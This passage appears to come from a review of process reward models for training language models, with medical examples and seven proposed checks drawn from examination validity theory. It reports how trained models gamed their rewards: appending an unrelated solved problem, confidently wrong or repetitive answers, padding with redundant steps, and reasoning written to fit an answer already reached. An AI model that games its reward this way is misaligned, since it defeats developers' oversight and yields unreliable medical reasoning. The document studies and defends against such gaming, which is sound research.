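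Rahman and colleagues' model learned to attempt the problem it had been given and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model scored the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on two sets of competition problems dropped to nearly zero.

Models can also exploit rewards for confidence. Rahman and colleagues tested a method that rewards a model for being certain of its output. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after 150 updates because the model had learned to give confidently wrong answers. When they rewarded agreement among 16 attempts at the same problem, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

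### Rubric rewards in medicine and other open-ended tasks

In mathematics, researchers can see when a model exploits its reward because accuracy falls while the reward rises. In open-ended tasks, the same judge may both supply the reward and measure improvement, so exploitation can look like progress. Yang and colleagues warn that trained models and their judges can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. DeepSeek found that model judges were resistant to exploitation when they compared a short answer with a known one, but the approach generalized poorly to open-ended and long-form writing.

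Murphy and Saenz's dosing simulation is a useful medical example because it has an independent measure of success. It rewarded the model for asking informative questions rather than for meeting a rubric. When that reward was largest, the model asked almost three times as many questions per patient, but its average result got worse. A judge who scored only how much the model learned about the patient would have recorded an improvement.

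A rubric that gives a mark for every finding that supports the diagnosis can encourage the same behaviour. For the woman who became breathless after her knee replacement, a model could write that her oxygen is low, that it is below the normal range and that she isn't getting enough oxygen. All three statements are true but describe the same finding, and a judge that checks them one at a time might credit all three.

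Models can also exploit a reward model that detects some errors more reliably than others. The reward model from MedPRMBench caught 97.5% of incorrect numbers but only 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. If a developer used it in training and penalised both errors equally, a model that skipped a required calculation would have a 53% chance of being penalised. The reward would therefore favour skipping hard calculations, where the model's chance of getting the number wrong was above about 55%.

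FaithMed gives its rubric a small weight relative to the final answer, which limits how much a model gains by tailoring its reasoning to the judge. That limit disappears when every attempt at a question fails, because only the rubric scores then guide the update. The protection is therefore weakest on the hardest questions, where the model has the most to learn.

### What the defences achieved

The most common defence is to combine process rewards with a check of the final answer. Cheng and colleagues used process rewards on all 8,000 of their training problems and supplied known answers for a random tenth of them. They tested the best saved version of each model.

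| Average over five tests | Before training | Final answers only | Process rewards only | Process rewards and 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The mixture did best for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest gain, five points over final answers, but nearly all of it came from a single test, on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged about 46% and final answers about 45%. The general Qwen2.5-7B model improved more evenly across the tests.

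Mixing process rewards with checks against known answers doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used Cheng and colleagues' code with two new reward models and the same 10% of known answers. In four of the six combinations of reward model and trained model, the trained model still exploited the reward in at least one run. Answer checkers also make mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a mixed run, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving those responses no reward didn't help much.

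Another defence is to give credit for good steps only when the whole solution succeeds. Rahman and colleagues rewarded steps judged correct in solutions that did better than others in the same group, and penalised steps judged incorrect in those that did worse. This raised average accuracy on three tests to 44.0%, from 41.1% when every step was rewarded or penalised according to the whole solution. The method still needed a penalty on extra steps, because without one, responses grew so long that the reward model missed most of the errors.

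Rahman and colleagues stopped models from appending a solved problem by giving no reward unless a response contained exactly one final answer with nothing after it. Under these format rules, training with their best reward model produced 47.4% accuracy on six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The reward model examined every step, but the trained model received only one score for the whole response, based on the reward model's final verdict.

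Developers can also keep updating the judge as the trained model changes. Rahman and colleagues compare their results with published figures for Tango, a system by Zha and colleagues that trains the judge and the model together. On the five tests that both papers report, Tango averages 49.5%, against 45.2% for Rahman and colleagues' training on known answers. The two systems differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from updating the judge. Teaching a reward model to reject known exploits may leave others undiscovered, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) does not treat such training as sufficient evidence of robustness.

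### Where process rewards held up

Gadetsky and colleagues provide the best evidence that exploitation is avoidable. They trained two reward models on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

The two reward models were almost equally good at choosing among eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%, but they had very different effects in training. With the human-labelled version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With the unlabelled version, it completed training with no sign of exploitation and scored 82.9% on a standard test, compared with 80.1% when trained on known answers. A smaller mathematics model also completed training safely and averaged about four points more than when trained on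 known answers. The general Qwen2.5-7B model exploited both reward models.

The researchers don't know why the unlabelled version was more robust. Both versions used the lowest-score rule, so that rule can't explain the difference. The result also shows that a good selection score is weak evidence of safety in training.

Process rewards can also make learning faster. Cheng and colleagues' models needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy with the lowest-score rule as with final-answer training. A developer can keep that benefit by stopping training before the model starts to exploit the rewards, provided an independent test shows when to stop.

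Some studies report better reasoning as well as better answers. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) concerns models that write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Training with an existing process reward model increased the reward but didn't improve performance. A new reward for reasoning that supported a correct final answer improved both accuracy and the agreement between reasoning and answer. In medicine, FaithMed and Jung and colleagues' image-reasoning system also improved both reasoning and answers, although the measures of reasoning resembled what was rewarded in training.

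In these three cases, the reward depended partly on a known answer. Gadetsky and colleagues' result is the exception, but it comes from mathematics models that were already strong. None of this evidence shows that a medical model could train safely for long on a rubric alone.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A process reward model scores only the text a model writes, so a high step score can't establish *faithfulness*, which is how far the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

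The shortcuts that Zhou and colleagues found in a small medical model suggest how large the gap can be between a model's stated reasoning and what produced its answer. In nearly half of the model's correct responses, the stated reasoning wasn't enough to reach the answer, so something unstated must have contributed, even if only a lucky guess. The invalid shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found in frontier models measure faithfulness less directly, because a model can describe a shortcut openly.

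Neither study counted cases where a model wrote sound reasoning to fit an answer it already had. If the case of the breathless woman was in its training data, a model could retrieve the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism from memory, then write a sound argument for it from her swollen calf and low oxygen. Experts would find the argument sufficient, and a process reward model would give it full marks.

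Rewarding or penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to change what it writes rather than what it does. But Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason for hope. Irrelevant details in the questions reduced accuracy much less when training also required the written reasoning to be enough to reach the answer. If the model had changed only its explanations, those details should have reduced accuracy just as much.

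## Checks to run on a process reward before training on it

Examiners can find out whether a scoring rule is easy to beat before anyone sits the test. Lubarsky and colleagues only had to calculate what a script concordance candidate would score by always answering 0. Developers can test a process reward the same way, before a model learns to exploit it.

Researchers have begun to apply validity theory to AI evaluation, though mostly to benchmarks and not to training rewards. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of them had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and almost half had no evidence or argument to show that they measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 benchmarks agree with tests of similar abilities and differ from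 tests of other abilities.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts an approach from educational testing in which designers state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, then list what must be true for that conclusion to hold. For a process reward, the conclusion is that a model trained to raise the score will reason better about new patients. Each of the seven checks below tests something this conclusion depends on.

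| Check | Examination problem behind it | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responses that ignore the case | Always answering 0 | Tried on mathematics rewards |
| 2. Needless steps | Marks for thoroughness | Tried on mathematics rewards |
| 3. Incremental validity | Long problems that repeated multiple-choice scores | Tried on AI judges of coding agents |
| 4. Variation between cases | Content specificity | Tried on benchmarks and essay marking; a proposal for step labels |
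| 5. Relabelling and starting beliefs | Experts who disagreed with themselves | A proposal by analogy |
| 6. One decisive fact | Right answers from habit | Tried on mathematics rewards and AI judges; a proposal for medical rewards |
| 7. Repeat after training | Candidates who study the scoring rules | Partly tried, in mathematics, factual questions and simulated clinical tasks |

### 1. Score responses that ignore the case

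The designer writes about ten responses that require no knowledge of the patient and uses the reward to score them on a few hundred cases. These responses should include an empty reply, a polite opening, a template with generic reasons, and a confident argument for the most common diagnosis. The reward fails this check if any of them scores about as well as the model's ordinary responses.

Another version of the check removes the problem from the reward model's input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Its choices were correct 66.5% of the time on average over four tests, and 66.1% when the problem was removed. This suggests that a sound solution to a different problem might score well, a weakness that Rahman and colleagues' model exploited in training. It doesn't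 prove that the reward model makes no use of the problem, because a good solution usually restates it.

Designers should also test how the reward scores very short responses. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a reward for avoiding unsupported sentences. Within a few training updates, one model's responses became much shorter, because saying less was the safest way to avoid mistakes. The final reward gave a fixed penalty to any response too short to judge.

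### 2. Add correct but needless steps

For this check, the designer adds true but redundant statements to both sound and flawed solutions. In the case of the breathless woman, an added statement might restate that her oxygen is low. The reward fails the check if the additions raise scores or make the scores less able to distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, worked out when padding raises an average score. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the overall average by

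$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right).$$

Suppose a flawed solution has five steps with an average score of 0.6. Adding five restatements that score 0.9 each raises its average to 0.75. Adding the same restatements to a sound solution that already averages 0.9 leaves its average unchanged, so padding both solutions halves the gap between them.

Shihab and colleagues tested five reward models on 4,687 mathematics solutions. Padding raised the score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions under the Qwen reward model, compared with 11.8% under Skywork. Under a third model, Math-Shepherd, padding slightly lowered the average score, but the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.25, which a designer checking only for higher scores would have missed.

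Tiwari and colleagues found that making existing steps wordier changed the Qwen model's scores by only about 0.01. But they added no steps, and they used the lowest step score as the overall score. An extra step can't raise that minimum by itself. Designers should therefore combine step scores in this check the same way they will in training.

Someone also has to confirm that the added text is redundant. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether edits changed what a scientific claim asserted. They agreed at least 97% of the time on reordering and reformatting, but only 69% of the time on padding and 40% on added explanations. Doctors may also disagree about whether a normal finding is worth recording.

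### 3. Measure what the process score adds

The designer records outcome and process scores for several models, or for saved versions of one model, and measures how often each succeeds on new cases. The designer then predicts that success rate from the outcome score alone, and again from both scores. The process reward fails this check if adding the process score doesn't improve predictions for models that weren't used to fit the predictor.

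These invented results for eight versions of a model show a reward that fails. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Outcome score | Process score | Success on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 47 |
| F | 75 | 70 | 58 |
| G | 80 | 75 | 63 |
| H | 85 | 90 | 62 |

The process score adds little to the outcome score as a predictor of success on new cases. The process score correlates with success at 0.90, and the outcome score at 0.94. The outcome score alone explains 88.5% of the variation in success, and both scores together explain 89.2%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points. With only eight versions, adding a column of random numbers instead of the process score would produce a gain of about two points on average.

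Adding the process score makes the predictions slightly worse. Predicting each version's success from the other seven gives an average error of 5.5 percentage points with the outcome score alone and 6.6 with both. Norcini and colleagues' regressions showed a similar overlap between patient management problems and multiple-choice questions.

A real check needs far more data, and passing it can also be misleading. If the outcome score comes from only a few cases, adding a process score may improve predictions just because it is another noisy measure of the same ability. The designer should compare the benefit of adding the process score with the benefit of spending the same money on outcome scores for more cases.

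In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this check on 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write tests for software bugs. The agents could see whether a test failed on the faulty code, as it should, but not whether it would pass once the bug was fixed. The researchers predicted this hidden result from the visible one and the cost of the attempt, then added an AI judge's ratings of the agent's work as a further predictor.

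Each set of predictions was scored by its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based on the visible result and cost scored about 0.83. Four smaller judges each added at most 0.023, which could be due to chance, while the largest added 0.050. Simple counts, such as the number of files the agent read and tests it ran, could replace more than half of the largest judge's contribution.

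The designer also has to hide the outcome from the judge. When Yan and colleagues added the visible result to their largest judge's input, its ratings alone predicted success much better (0.83, up from 0.73), although the input contained nothing more about the agent's reasoning. The judge that labelled Med-PRM's training data was given the correct answers, so its labels would not be suitable for this check.

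The ratings were most useful when the visible result was least conclusive. Among the 722 attempts whose tests correctly failed on the faulty code, 42% of those rated above the median succeeded, compared with 17% of the rest. The judges were general models following a rubric, so trained process reward models might do better or worse.

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) reports a weaker test. Among only the correct answers, a process reward correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with another model's ratings of the reasoning. The reward therefore measured something besides correctness, but the correlation doesn't show that the reward predicts later success.

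A process score can fail this check and still help in training by showing which step deserves credit. Comparing models trained with and without the score tests that benefit more directly. In *PRIME* (2026), rewarding consistent reasoning as well as correct answers raised one model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%.

### 4. Estimate how much scores vary between cases

In a small pilot, several judges score several models on the same cases. The designer then estimates how much of the variation reflects stable differences between models ($\sigma^2_m$), how much the differences between models change from case to case ($\sigma^2_{mc}$), and how much they change from judge to judge ($\sigma^2_{mj}$). Leaving out smaller sources of error, the reliability with $n_c$ cases and $n_j$ judges is

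$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mc}/n_c + \sigma^2_{mj}/n_j}.$$

The plan fails if $R$ is too low for the intended use, for example below 0.8. Labelling more steps in the same cases doesn't reduce either error term, so the designer should usually add cases first, as examiners learned to do.

With a single judge, however, adding cases raises reliability only up to a limit. Suppose the three variances are 1, 3 and 0.3. One judge scoring 100 cases gives a reliability of 0.75, and even unlimited cases would give only 0.77. Three judges scoring the same 30 cases give 0.83, with 90 ratings instead of 100.

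*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this limit on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the limit was 0.60 or 0.80 depending on which AI judges were included. Asking judges to pick the better of two responses instead of giving a rating raised it to 0.99. But a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second.

The main source of error depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between judges, including their disagreements about particular items, accounted for about 60% of the variation in safety ratings. In a multiple-choice test with no judge, about 80% of the variation came from the questions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that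 adding tasks made essay scores more reliable for both human and AI raters. Neither study compared labelling more cases with labelling more reasoning steps, so the advice on that choice comes from the examinations.

### 5. Relabel after an interval and record starting beliefs

Before labelling a step, each expert states how likely the leading diagnosis seems and whether they would consider the proposed action. A few months later, the experts label some of the same steps again without seeing their earlier answers. The labels fail if experts often contradict themselves or if the labels mostly reflect what the experts believed before the step.

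This proposal comes from the 2019 study of gastroenterologists, who often changed their answers after nine months and usually disagreed about an action before they saw the new finding. Studies such as MedPRMBench report how often two physicians agreed, but that agreement doesn't show that each physician would give the same label later.

Inconsistent labels also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose experts label each step "right" or "wrong" twice, and the two labels match for 80% of steps. If their mistakes are random and equally common in both directions, each label has about an 11% chance of being wrong. A perfect reward model would then appear to be wrong on about 11% of steps.

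Differences in starting beliefs help explain why experts disagree. If two doctors disagree only because they began with different probabilities, the designer can add information to the case or accept both labels, but an average of the labels would represent neither doctor's view.

Developers can repeat this check on an AI judge within minutes, but they need to make sure it judges the step again each time. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned stored copies of earlier answers, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

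### 6. Change one decisive fact

In the case of the breathless woman, the designer could replace the clear chest X-ray with one showing a collapsed lung, which would explain her pain, breathlessness and low oxygen. The reward should then score the old argument for a blood clot lower. A model given the altered case should also write different reasoning and reach a different leading diagnosis. The reward fails the check if the old argument keeps its score, or if the model scores well by mentioning the new X-ray and then repeating its old conclusion.

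The designer should also make changes that don't matter, such as rewording a sentence, because a reward that reacts to every change would pass the first test. Chen and colleagues ran both tests on seven AI judges, and people decided which edits changed a claim's meaning. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected 21% of the edits that removed a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". A judge with this weakness might not penalise a medical model for treating suggestive evidence as conclusive.

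Reward models for mathematics were better at detecting altered numbers. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a problem but not in its solution, scores fell by an average of 0.85 for the Qwen reward model and 0.45 for Skywork. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered Qwen's scores by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15.

Designers could test a process reward on the pairs of medical cases that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built in *MedEinst* to test models' diagnoses. In each of the 5,383 pairs, changing the key evidence changes the diagnosis. Physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%.

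Writing new pairs is harder. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models tried to make small changes that would shift the answer to a medical question, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. The most common fault was a plausible change that left the answer the same. A useful rule from *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) is to change one group of related findings and leave the rest of the case unchanged. Clinicians should still check the edited cases.

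### 7. Repeat the checks after training

Messick held that evidence about a score's validity includes the consequences of using it. For a process reward, the main consequence is the model that training produces. The designer should therefore repeat the earlier checks on responses from several points in training, using new cases and a measure of success that the reward doesn't influence. The reward fails if its scores keep rising while success on that measure stalls or falls, or if it fails a check that it passed before.

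A process reward can pass its checks before training and still fail during training, as happened when Tiwari and colleagues' model collapsed under the Qwen reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar collapse into generic replies when a general language model supplied the reward.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a useful way to run this check. The researchers used rewards from an AI judge to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They then recalculated the reward on new questions using the true answers, and counted how often a trained model declined to answer questions it had answered correctly before training. One lenient judge had accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and models trained with it learned to answer everything.

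The designer should include enough rare, dangerous cases in the test and report the results on them separately. If a model mishandles one emergency in ten, a test with two emergencies has only a 19% chance of revealing the problem, while a test with 29 has a 95% chance. Murphy and Saenz's diagnosis test had only two such cases. They tried a version of training that separated gathering information from making the decision. After 40 updates, the model trained this way did well on the high-risk cases, but it had lost that advantage by the end of training.

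### Where the comparison with examinees breaks down

A candidate usually takes an exam once or twice, whereas training samples many thousands of responses and reinforces those that score well. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, a trick that appears in one response in 10,000 will turn up about eight times in a single pass. A weakness that examiners could safely ignore may therefore ruin a training run. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real candidates were always answering 0, but a model trained on script concordance scores might well learn to do so.

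Most candidates also want to be good doctors. They expect to treat patients, and many would study parts of medicine that the examination didn't test. A model may have good habits from earlier training, but a reward does nothing to preserve them unless they affect the score.

Findings about people may not hold for models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that researchers must show that a human psychological trait exists in a language model before they measure it. Content specificity, for example, may be stronger or weaker in models than in doctors, so designers should measure it in models directly.

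A reward often has to make finer distinctions than an examination does, because training often compares several attempts by one model at the same case, whereas examiners compare people with different knowledge. Those attempts may be so similar that judging errors outweigh the real differences. Anand found that, among leading models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. A reliability estimate from a varied group of models can therefore overstate how reliable the reward will be in training.

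Models are much easier to retest than people. A candidate who sees the same patient twice remembers the first attempt and gets tired, but a developer can run the same saved model on hundreds of altered cases without either problem. This makes it easy to test fixed responses, padding and changed facts. Clinicians still have to confirm which facts are decisive and which steps are needless, and their time is still expensive, as it was for the examiners.
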